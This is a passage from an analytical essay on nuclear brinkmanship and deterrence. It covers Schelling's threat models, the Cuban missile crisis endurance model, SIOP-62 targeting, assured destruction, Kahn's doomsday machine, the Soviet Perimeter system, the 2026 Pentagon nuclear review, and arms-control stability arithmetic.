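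This ceiling assumes that A bears the whole risk before B can comply. Schelling illustrated the problem with a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Even if the hitchhiker intends to obey, both could die in a crash before the gun is out. The quicker the hitchhiker can comply, the less risk the driver bears and the faster the driver can dare to go. But if the car were safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would have no usable threat, because no speed would create a risk of a crash without making one certain.

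A deterrent threat is different, because A runs little extra risk unless B attacks. It might then seem best for A to threaten certain war, since a threat that works costs nothing to carry out. Schelling's objection was that threats can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with their size. B's leaders might misunderstand the warning, or be unable to stop an ally, or want the province at any price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a failure, and A can choose between threatening certain war and threatening a chance of war just above 1%. The expected values for A are roughly

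- certain war: 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −73
- a 1% chance of war: 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 26.

Either threat would deter B if B understood it and could obey, but the smaller one leaves A far better off if the threat fails. In this example, threatening certain war is better for A than making no threat only if the chance of failure is below about 3%.

### What if the war would also kill people elsewhere?

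These calculations include only A and B. Schelling imagined a European country that sent a nuclear-armed missile over the Soviet Union every day until Soviet troops left Hungary. He described the risk that all-out war posed to that country and the Soviet Union, and added "the rest of the world" in brackets.

The famine studies suggest that most of the deaths could occur in the rest of the world. Suppose a war between A and B would cause a loss of 1,000 for each of them and 5,000 for people in other countries. A government that gives those people the same weight as its own would count a loss of 6,000.

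| Who counts the outsiders' loss | B withdraws if the risk is above | A accepts the risk if it is below | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 3% | 1% to 3% |
| Only A | 1% | 0.5% | None |
| Only B | 0.17% | 3% | 0.17% to 3% |
| Both | 0.17% | 0.5% | 0.17% to 0.5% |

If only A counts the outsiders, it loses its leverage, because it will not run a risk above 0.5% and B will not concede unless the risk is at least 1%. With these numbers, A loses its leverage whenever the outsiders' loss is above 2,000. If both count the outsiders, A can still get its province back, because it cares about the province three times as much as B does, but the risk it needs to create is only a sixth as large. Concern for humanity therefore weakens a government's position if its rival does not share it, but makes the same bargain much less dangerous if both governments have it.

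Each government would do best in this bargain if its opponent cared about outsiders and it did not. A government that does care therefore has a reason to hide it, while one that does not has a reason to encourage humanitarian feeling abroad. A similar problem prevented agreement on atomic control in 1946, when each side wanted the other to take the first risk. This one is even harder to solve because inspectors can count bombs but cannot measure how much a leader would mind a famine in another country.

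### When neither side knows the other's limit

In a real crisis, A does not know exactly how much B wants the province or how much B fears a war. The political scientist Robert Powell built models of brinkmanship in which each government knows its own resolve but has only a rough idea of its opponent's. In his *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), the danger of disaster grows while a crisis lasts, and each government must decide whether to hold on or give way. Because of the uncertainty, a less resolved government can sometimes win by bluffing, which weakens the rule that the side with more at stake prevails. The uncertainty also creates the danger, because two governments that knew each other's limits could settle the dispute at once.

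Powell also identified a difficulty with Schelling's theory. If leaders remain in control, a limited nuclear attack should stay limited, because neither side would have a reason to turn it into a suicidal war. With little left to chance, any leverage would come from punishment, meaning the damage a government had already done and could still do. Pauly and McDermott summarize this as a distinction between a "risk model", in which escalation is uncontrolled, and a "punishment model", in which leaders control it.

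Military strength had almost no role in the standard models. But a government that sends more troops can improve its chance of winning while raising the risk that the fighting will turn nuclear. Powell added this trade-off in a 2015 model and found that a challenger will use less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, came to a less reassuring conclusion by assuming that the nuclear risk depends on how long a conventional war lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for accidents, misread signals and attacks on the wrong target. Let w be the defender's chance of winning, n the rate at which such events turn the war nuclear, and a the speed at which wars end by conventional means. The chance of a nuclear ending is then

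n / (n + a / (w × (1 − w))).

If n and a are both 1, an evenly matched war has a 20% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 8%. A government may therefore use more force to finish a war before it turns nuclear. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively.

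Schram also found that nuclear risk can weaken deterrence. It makes war worse for the defender as well as the attacker, and a defender who no longer wants to fight will not deter anyone. This is the same problem as the ceiling on A's risk. However, the model leaves out bargaining during the war, which was important to Schelling. Neither government makes any further decisions once the fighting starts, so neither can use the rising danger to negotiate an end to it.

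### The Cuban missile crisis as a contest of endurance

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. On October 22, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The blockade could stop more missiles from arriving but could not remove those already there. Much of its leverage came from the chance that a clash at sea or a commander's mistake would start a war. On October 28, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and he had also secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within a few months.

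Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a slow version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The model has 13 rounds, one for each day from October 16 to 28. Each day, both governments choose whether to concede or hold out. If one concedes, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both concede, neither gains or loses. If both hold out, there is a chance of disaster, which rises every day. In a disaster, each government loses an amount between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Each government knows how much it would lose but not how much its opponent would.

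A government that expects to suffer more from a war will concede earlier. The one government in ten whose cost of war is below 1 will never concede, because it would rather have the war than lose. Dixit and his co-authors used these assumptions to work backward from the last day and find when each kind of government would concede. The table shows six of the 13 days.

| Date | Assumed chance of disaster that day if both hold out | A government concedes if war would cost it more than | Chance that each government concedes that day | Chance that disaster has struck by the end of the day |
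|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 2% | 1% |
| October 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 14% | 19% |
| October 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 18% | 30% |
| October 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 23% | 46% |
| October 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 21% | 53% |
| October 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 16% | 58% |

The 58% in the last row is not good evidence of how close the world came to nuclear war, because the inputs are guesses, as Dixit and colleagues stress in their 2023 version. They based the middle of the series partly on Kennedy, who put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began and later at "between one out of three and even". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst advising the government, put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later decided that more senior officials had been right to give much higher figures, because they were losing more control than he had known.

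Several simplifications probably make the total too high. The model has a 14% chance of disaster by October 21, but Kennedy kept the discovery secret until October 22, so Khrushchev could not have been deciding each day whether to concede before then. The 100% on the last day assumes that an American attack on Cuba was certain to end in catastrophe. The governments in the model also cannot compromise or lower the risk without conceding. In reality, the American navy let a tanker through without boarding it, some Soviet ships turned back, and the missiles in Turkey became part of a deal.

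The chance that a government will concede peaks on October 26 and then falls, even as the danger keeps rising, because most governments that fear war have already given in and the remaining ones are tougher. A government that keeps raising the risk, hoping the other side will soon give in, may therefore be threatening the kind of opponent that will not.

According to the historical record that Dixit and colleagues use, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. By October 25, it was willing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba, but it agreed to "look around" for a better deal. The American government knew none of this. The most dangerous days came afterward, and on October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. It seems that in those last days both governments exposed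 much of the world to a risk of nuclear war while they settled the terms of an agreement that the Soviet government was already prepared to accept.

### Who or what supplies the chance?

Schelling wrote that the uncertainty had to come from outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott object that an accident does not remove the leader's choice. Unless a machine launches the missiles automatically, someone has to decide to use them. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, nuclear war would follow only if somebody responded. In the climbing analogy, a person who slips is more likely to land on a ledge than to fall all the way down, and can then try to climb back up.

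Pauly and McDermott therefore look for the chance in how people behave after something goes wrong. They identify three sources:

- accidents, such as a mechanical failure or a plane that strays over the border
- loss of self-control, when a leader acts out of anger or panic, or misreads a warning
- loss of control over others, when a subordinate acts without permission or the enemy reacts more strongly than expected

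Anger tends to make people take more risks and feel more confident of winning, while fear tends to make them more cautious. Leaders in a crisis also have little time to think, and they often overestimate their control over events. An opponent cannot know which of these tendencies will prevail. So a threat can be frightening even if carrying it out would be foolish and the leader who made it can still choose not to.

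This is a good answer to Powell's objection, since a leader who controls the weapons can still lose self-control. But Pauly and McDermott go too far when they say Schelling's theory "discounts humans". Schelling listed panic and madness among the causes of unintended war, and he described how a decision might depend on who was in the room and how forcefully they spoke. Pauly and McDermott's evidence is also indirect, drawn mostly from general psychology and selected historical cases, because there have been too few nuclear crises to test how leaders behave in them.

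A government that lets local commanders use nuclear weapons, or does not fit locks that prevent unauthorized use, makes an accident or a rash decision more likely, but it also makes its threats more believable. Schelling thought that governments should normally keep the chance of accidental war as low as possible, especially in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike first. Yet he also suggested that a government losing a limited war might want to keep the risk of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero". Eliminating that risk would deprive the government of a source of leverage.

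Richard Nixon tried to create the uncertainty by pretending to be reckless. He told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, an approach he called his "madman theory". In October 1969, he sent 18 bombers with thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace. Two of them accidentally flew dangerously close to each other, so the real risk may have been greater than he meant to suggest. The plan failed. A North Vietnamese official later explained that his government could see American troops leaving, which meant that Nixon's "big stick" was getting smaller.

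A more convincing show of madness might not have helped, because every threat includes a promise that the danger will end if the other side gives in, and nobody can rely on that promise from someone who seems truly mad. Dixit and colleagues raise the same problem about the Cuban missile crisis, when the American military chiefs still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. If Khrushchev had thought that Kennedy could not restrain the chiefs, he would have had no reason to withdraw. Successful brinkmanship therefore requires a leader who might fail to prevent a war but can be trusted to end the danger as soon as the opponent complies.

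## How did governments turn mutual destruction into war plans and budgets?

Schelling explained how a government could bargain with a risk of war, but military planners still had to choose targets, and budget officials had to decide how many weapons to buy. In the United States, these two groups did not always work from the same theory. The best-known American formula, "assured destruction", was mainly a rule for deciding when to stop buying weapons. The officers who wrote the war plans continued to target Soviet weapons and bases as well as cities, and their stated objective was to "prevail".

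### From averting war to surviving the first blow

The starting point was *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), in which Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, wrote that the main purpose of America's armed forces had been to win wars but from now on must be to avert them. To do this, the country had to be sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack, but it did not necessarily need more bombs than its enemy. If 2,000 bombs could destroy a country's economy, a government with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000.

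President Eisenhower's government wanted to contain the Soviet Union without paying for an army as big as the Soviet one, and bombers were cheaper. In January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our choosing". Journalists called this "massive retaliation". The threat became less believable as the Soviet Union built bombers and missiles that could reach American cities, because a president who carried it out over a border war in Asia would risk those cities.

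Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force, doubted that the retaliation would reach its targets. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), he listed what a bomber or missile had to do after an enemy attack. It had to survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its target despite any shelters. Losses at each step multiply, so if a fifth of 500 bombers survive, four-fifths of those get the order, three-quarters of the rest reach the Soviet Union and half of these get through, only 30 drop their bombs. Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence depended on a second-strike capability, and that keeping one would take constant effort and money.

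His argument gave the government good reasons to protect its forces by keeping bombers on alert and putting missiles in submarines and concrete silos. But the danger was less urgent than he thought. In 1961, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

### 1,060 aim points

By 1960, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, had its own atomic war plans, and so did the U.S. commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific. They often planned to strike the same places. The U.S. government merged these plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that President Kennedy received that September, describes how the planners built it.

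The planners began with a list of more than 80,000 potential targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and cut it to 3,729 installations. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With at least 14 hours, it could launch 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons. The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in their targets. The president could spare Eastern European countries, except for their air defenses, and could in principle order the forces to spare cities. The chiefs warned Kennedy that any partial attack would carry "grave risks", because they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole".

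In a June 1961 report, the Joint Chiefs estimated that an attack with the full force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and about 104 million people in China. They estimated 2.6 million casualties in Poland, which had Soviet air defense sites. The target list included almost every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more. This account comes from *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research institute that gets such papers declassified. The post gives the Soviet share as 54%, although 108 million is half of 217 million, and it uses "killed" and "casualties" loosely.

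Much of this destruction came from a rule about certainty. The planners wanted a 95% chance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States. Suppose one weapon has a 60% chance of getting through and destroying its target. The chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is then

1 − 0.4ⁿ,

which is 84% for two weapons, 94% for three and 97% for four. The planners would have to send four weapons to meet their standard, although two would do most of the job, and every extra weapon that did get through would add blast, fire and fallout. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, with 12 times the combined yield of the bomb that devastated Nagasaki. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him.

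Even an attack on this scale would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The chiefs told the White House that a US first strike would severely damage only 42% of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Kennedy had heard in July how many Americans a Soviet attack might kill. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) quotes an official study which estimated that a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright.

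During the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed a smaller alternative. A staff summary of his memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), describes a surprise attack by a few aircraft on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy knew of the idea but was more interested in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons. The first war plan revised under his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was still massively destructive.

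These planners considered people outside the target countries for the sake of the war effort. The Joint Chiefs limited the weapons that planners could use near friendly forces and allies, and tried not to alienate Eastern Europeans who might welcome an American victory. Nobody had yet worked out that smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests on other continents.

### How much destruction was enough?

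In June 1962, McNamara announced that in a nuclear war the United States would try to destroy Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. This strategy of targeting an enemy's nuclear forces is called counterforce. The Air Force soon used it to argue for more missiles, because every new Soviet missile was another target. It wanted as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and the head of the Strategic Air Command talked of 10,000.

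McNamara needed a standard that did not grow with the Soviet arsenal, so he chose assured destruction, which meant having enough weapons left after a Soviet attack to destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and industry. By 1968, that share was a fifth to a quarter of the people and half of the industry. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's analysis office, and K. Wayne Smith published the underlying calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The calculations are based on an assumed Soviet population of 247 million in 1972, and the last column is derived from their figures.

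| One-megaton weapons delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

The first weapons would fall on the largest cities, and later ones on smaller and smaller places. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 delivered megatons would add only one percentage point to the industrial damage, so McNamara's office treated about 400 as enough. McNamara stopped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, partly for political reasons. He reportedly told Kennedy that this was the fewest he could propose to Congress "without getting murdered".

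Assured destruction helped hold down spending, but it was a weak theory of what would deter Soviet leaders. McNamara's 1965 standard was to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of industry. The standard was later lowered without new evidence that less damage would be enough to deter them. In the table, industrial damage levels off sharply at 400 megatons, but deaths keep rising well beyond that, so the stopping point depended on which kind of damage the analysts thought mattered. The table counts only Soviet losses, so deaths in other countries do not appear as a cost or as a reason to stop sooner.

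### How MAD got its name

McNamara had used "assured destruction" to describe what American forces should be able to do. Donald Brennan, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, added "mutual" and pointed out the acronym in *The New York Times* in 1971. He wrote that mutual assured destruction as a goal of policy was "almost literally, mad". He accepted that both countries were vulnerable but thought that governments should try to escape that vulnerability. He wanted missile defenses, which the two governments were then negotiating to limit. Supporters of deterrence later adopted the term, often without meaning it as an insult.

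Brennan's colleague Herman Kahn had already devised a harder test in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer deep underground, connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. The government would explain this to the Soviet leaders and leave itself no way to intervene.

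Kahn thought this doomsday machine totally unsatisfactory because it was not controllable, even though it is nearly perfect as a deterrent. The threat is as frightening as a threat can be, it does not depend on a president's willingness to retaliate, and Kahn guessed that the machine would cost less than the forces the country was already buying. If deterrence were the only aim, the United States should have built one. But some failure is always possible, and a failure of the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

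The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose that ordinary deterrence would fail in a way that kills 200 million people, while the machine would kill all 3 billion people alive in 1960. If f is the chance that ordinary deterrence fails and d the chance that the machine does, the machine causes fewer expected deaths only if

d × 3,000 million < f × 200 million, or d < f / 15.

It would have to be at least 15 times as reliable. Anyone who also values the generations that would never be born would ask for much more.

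Kahn had worried that some colonel would write a formal requirement for the machine, but he found that almost everyone rejected it, except a few scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence work. Senior officers thought it looked unprofessional, and senior civilians liked it even less. Kahn then asked how many lives it would be acceptable to risk to prevent an attack, if 3 billion was too many. He believed that the United States and its allies would reluctantly risk 100 or 200 million. This limit is some evidence that officials were not indifferent to the survival of humanity, but it was well above the death toll of any previous war, and the people who would bear the risk had no part in setting it.

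### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built the nearest real equivalent, Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985 and would allow the Soviet Union to retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the leaders and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch special rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below.

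Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter left the decision to human officers, and it would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy rather than set off a device to kill everyone. Yet those missiles could have made up much of an arsenal big enough to cause the worst famine that Xia's team modelled. The officers would have had to decide in a bunker, cut off from their superiors, with very little information.

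The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known only in 1993. A secret system cannot deter an enemy, so its purpose was probably to reassure Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would have less reason to launch on a radar warning that might be false. That made the world somewhat safer in a crisis, but it also added a new way for something to go wrong.

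### The case for aiming at weapons

Critics of assured destruction asked how a president should respond to a limited Soviet attack, such as one that destroyed a few American airfields. They argued that attacking Soviet cities would lead to the destruction of American ones, while doing nothing would be a defeat. In January 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced that the United States would plan smaller attacks on selected targets, which strategists call limited nuclear options. President Carter went further in July 1980 with a secret directive, PD-59. It put more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces, command posts and leaders' shelters, and on being able to fight for weeks or longer, so that no Soviet leader could expect to win.

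Colin Gray and Keith Payne objected in "Victory Is Possible" (1980) that American planners still had no idea how a nuclear war should end. Gray and Payne wanted the United States to attack the Soviet government's means of control and to protect its own population with counterforce strikes, civil defense and missile defense, which they hoped would keep American deaths to about 20 million. Reducing the harm an enemy could do, by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them, is called damage limitation.

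The argument has real force. If war might come by accident, as Schelling and Kahn both assumed, then losing 20 million people is far better than losing 100 million. A president who could limit the damage might also be more believable when promising to defend an ally. The difficulty is that limiting damage takes almost perfect performance. If an enemy has N warheads, and the attacker destroys a share k of them on the ground and intercepts a share i of the rest, the number that arrive is

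N × (1 − k) × (1 − i).

If an attacker destroys 90% of an enemy's 600 warheads and its defenses stop half of the rest, 30 still get through. If the enemy builds up to 1,200, the attacker must destroy 95% to get the same result. The enemy can also fire early if it believes an attack is coming, and it will be more tempted to do so the better the attacker's chances look. Attacking the other side's leaders, as PD-59 allowed, would also kill the people who could agree to stop.

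### Moscow, Paris and Beijing

Soviet officers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote about nuclear war mostly as something their forces should be ready to fight, if possible by striking just before the enemy did. The Soviet leaders' behavior suggests they didn't think they could win, though some American hawks took the officers' writings as proof that they did. After the Cold War, General Andrian Danilevich told American interviewers about a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff estimated that an American first strike would kill 80 million people. When Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, he trembled and repeatedly asked whether it was safe. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first, a promise Russia dropped in 1993.

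French governments never tried to match the Soviet arsenal. They relied on "deterrence of the strong by the weak", the idea that France only has to threaten more damage than conquering it would be worth. Charles de Gaulle reportedly said that nobody would lightly attack a country able to kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million Frenchmen. French planners also kept the option of a single limited strike as a final warning.

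China promised never to use nuclear weapons first when it tested its first bomb in 1964, and for decades it kept a small force meant only for retaliation. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) reports that a Chinese government paper from November 2025 repeated the promise but gave only a limited explanation of why the arsenal is growing so fast. Chinese officials could say that better American weapons and defenses mean a small force no longer guarantees retaliation, but American planners cannot be sure that this is the only reason.

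### The American review of 2026

In March 2026, the Pentagon announced a nuclear strategy review. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defense for nuclear deterrence, said it would examine the "two-peer problem" of deterring Russia and China together (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Five experts, including Payne, who co-wrote "Victory Is Possible", discuss it in Creedon, Edelman and colleagues' *Defining U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy for an Uncertain World* (2026). Several of them had recommended such a review.

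The Pentagon has not published it, and Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense who leads the work, said there would be no public release, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). But by law, Congress must receive a summary 60 days before any change in the president's guidance for using nuclear weapons takes effect. For now, the public evidence is what officials have said and what people familiar with the drafts told NBC News.

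Colby spoke on August 5 at a conference near Omaha, where the staff who wrote SIOP-62 had also worked. He wanted a plan that amounted to neither "we blow up the world" nor "We take them out, you know, problem solved", as Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. The first phrase is a crude but fair description of massive retaliation, and the second of counterforce. He proposed limited options that a president could rationally choose, and he said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, which American governments have usually refused to admit.

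NBC's sources said the strategy would emphasize shorter-range "tactical" weapons in a regional war with China or Russia and give less weight to damage limitation, according to an extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that this put off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, but did not mean giving up the capability against either.

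The reasoning goes back to the balance of resolve. Colby (2026), in *The Logic of America’s Defense Strategy*, a speech to military officers in May, warned that an enemy fighting close to home may care more about the outcome than Americans do. The United States would then be the side with less tolerance for risk. A limited strike seems to help because it costs less. Suppose an ally's territory is worth 30 to the United States, a limited exchange would do 5 units of damage to it, and a full nuclear war would do 1,000. If e is the chance that the exchange grows into a full war, a strike that was certain to save the territory would be worthwhile only if

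5 + e × 1,000 < 30, or e < 2.5%.

Nobody knows what e is. The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reported that Colby himself said one side in a regional war could mistake a military move for preparation for an all-out attack and respond far more heavily than expected. His supporters can answer that the options would mostly serve as deterrents. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, said more kinds of launchers would make an adversary less likely to even consider using nuclear weapons in a region.

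Supporters of a larger arsenal think Colby is giving up the advantage that makes limited threats believable. They argue that an enemy will not answer a small nuclear strike with a bigger one if it knows that the United States would win at every higher level. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study "more out of line" with President Trump's position. But the supporters' argument requires the near-perfect counterforce described above, now against two countries. The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns for smaller arsenals, says that argument is as untested as Colby's.

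The Arms Control Association welcomes the reported move away from damage limitation but strongly opposes adding tactical weapons, which it thinks would make nuclear war more likely. Its *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that damage limitation has driven up American and Russian weapon numbers for decades and gives Russia and China a reason to launch early. Without it, the association argues, the United States would have no plausible reason to match China's nuclear buildup. American policy still allows the first use of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, and Correll and Colby both said that this would not change. In 2022, as a private citizen, Colby had recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese forces and arms factories in a war over Taiwan.

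Assured destruction would probably remain in the background of any such plan. In 2011, Colby wrote that the United States should be able to deliver an "effectively annihilating" blow even after an enemy's first strike, and that the forces held in reserve should be able to destroy the attacker "as a functioning society" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*).

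## Did arms control reduce the danger or make it permanent?

In the late 1950s, most American officials and scholars treated disarmament and military policy as opposites. As Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, a group of strategists then argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in how both armed, because both could lose a war that neither wanted. Their approach, which they called arms control, was meant to make deterrence safer, and a good agreement did not have to remove any warheads. Arms control probably made a surprise attack less likely, and later treaties got rid of thousands of weapons. But it offered no way to end the two countries' ability to destroy each other, and part of its reasoning counted against looking for one.

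### The homeowner and the burglar

In April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about press reports that American bombers had taken off several times after radar picked up meteorites and birds. If Soviet bombers took off too, he said, each fleet might see the other over the Arctic and conclude that war had begun. That spring, Schelling was writing "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a paper on the same danger. It begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

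Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, reconstructs the mathematics. Give peace a value of 1 and a war in which both sides attack at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, where h is between 0 and 1, so both sides like peace best. If A thinks there is a chance p that B will attack, then attacking is worth h × (1 − p) to A, and waiting is worth (1 − p) − h × p. Attacking is better if

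p > 1 − h.

If h is 0.4, A should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If h is 0.9, that threshold drops to 10%.

Schelling wanted to show fear building up gradually, but this game has only two outcomes: either nobody attacks or both sides do. He replaced it with a model of warning systems. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also gives more false alarms, so it raises the chance that its owner will attack by mistake. The other side sees this and makes its own system more sensitive. Suppose that each extra percentage point of risk from B leads A to add a points to its own risk, and each extra point from A leads B to add b points. An initial rise of one point in B's risk then grows to

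1 / (1 − a × b).

The rise ends at 1.3 points if a and b are both 0.5, and at 5.3 points if they are both 0.9. If the product of a and b is 1 or more, the fear keeps growing. Schelling called the system stable if it settled down after a disturbance.

Schelling had learned this method in the 1940s, when he built Keynesian models of national income, and Wilson shows that he did not yet know RAND's work on protecting bombers and missiles. Wohlstetter read Schelling's paper and began to use the word "stable" for policies he had recommended for years. By the end of 1958, Schelling was also saying that deterrence was stable when both sides had a second-strike capability. Wilson concludes that strategists chose the idea of stability, partly to justify forces they already wanted, rather than discovering it in the logic of deterrence.

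This history is good reason for suspicion when a government defends a new weapon as "stabilizing". It also casts doubt on Schelling's confidence that the superpowers could survive a deliberate shock, such as the "selective" nuclear strikes he discussed in a paper for Kennedy during the Berlin crisis. But it does not make the idea of stability wrong, because anyone can work out from the weapons themselves what a country would gain by striking first.

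### Cooperation between enemies

Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the standard definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they described it as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They argued that enemies could cooperate to avoid an unwanted war, to make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and to limit the violence if war came anyway. Reducing the number of weapons might or might not serve these aims.

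Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) had already pointed out that weapons that can kill civilians but cannot hit the enemy's missiles give neither side a reason to strike first, so "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue". He compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages.

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year as Schelling and Halperin's book. He defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" and was skeptical of plans for world disarmament. He also warned that political conflicts start arms races and keep them going, and that no technical arrangement can stop governments from changing their minds. Krepon (2012) quotes these conclusions in *Hedley Bull*.

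### One warhead or ten

Strategic stability combines crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, with arms-race stability, in which neither side gains by racing to build more weapons.

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, A has to fire all 100 to attack all of B's silos. If every missile carries ten, A needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at each silo, and each silo then has a 4% chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2).

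| After A strikes first | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles A fires | 100 | 20 |
| Missiles A has left | 0 | 80 |
| Missiles B has left | 20 | 4 |
| Warheads B has left | 20 | 40 |

With one warhead per missile, A would do better to wait, since attacking would leave it with no missiles and its victim with 20. With ten warheads per missile, A would have 80 missiles left if it struck first and four if it struck second. If each warhead is aimed at a different silo, a missile with m warheads destroys m × 0.8 enemy missiles on average, so a first strike improves the attacker's position whenever m is 2 or more.

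In the last row, however, B has more warheads left in the dangerous case, enough to hit 40 cities. A government that cared only about avoiding retaliation would have no reason to attack in either case. But a government that already thinks war is coming may be tempted to attack the ten-warhead force, because striking first cuts the number of warheads it faces from 1,000 to 40. B knows this and may launch its missiles before it loses them.

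The ten-warhead force also encourages an arms race. To be sure of having 20 missiles left after such an attack, B would need 500, and A would see 5,000 warheads aimed at its silos. B could avoid the problem by putting its missiles in submarines, which A cannot find. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who advised several presidents, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that experts had recognized from the start that silos would not protect missiles forever.

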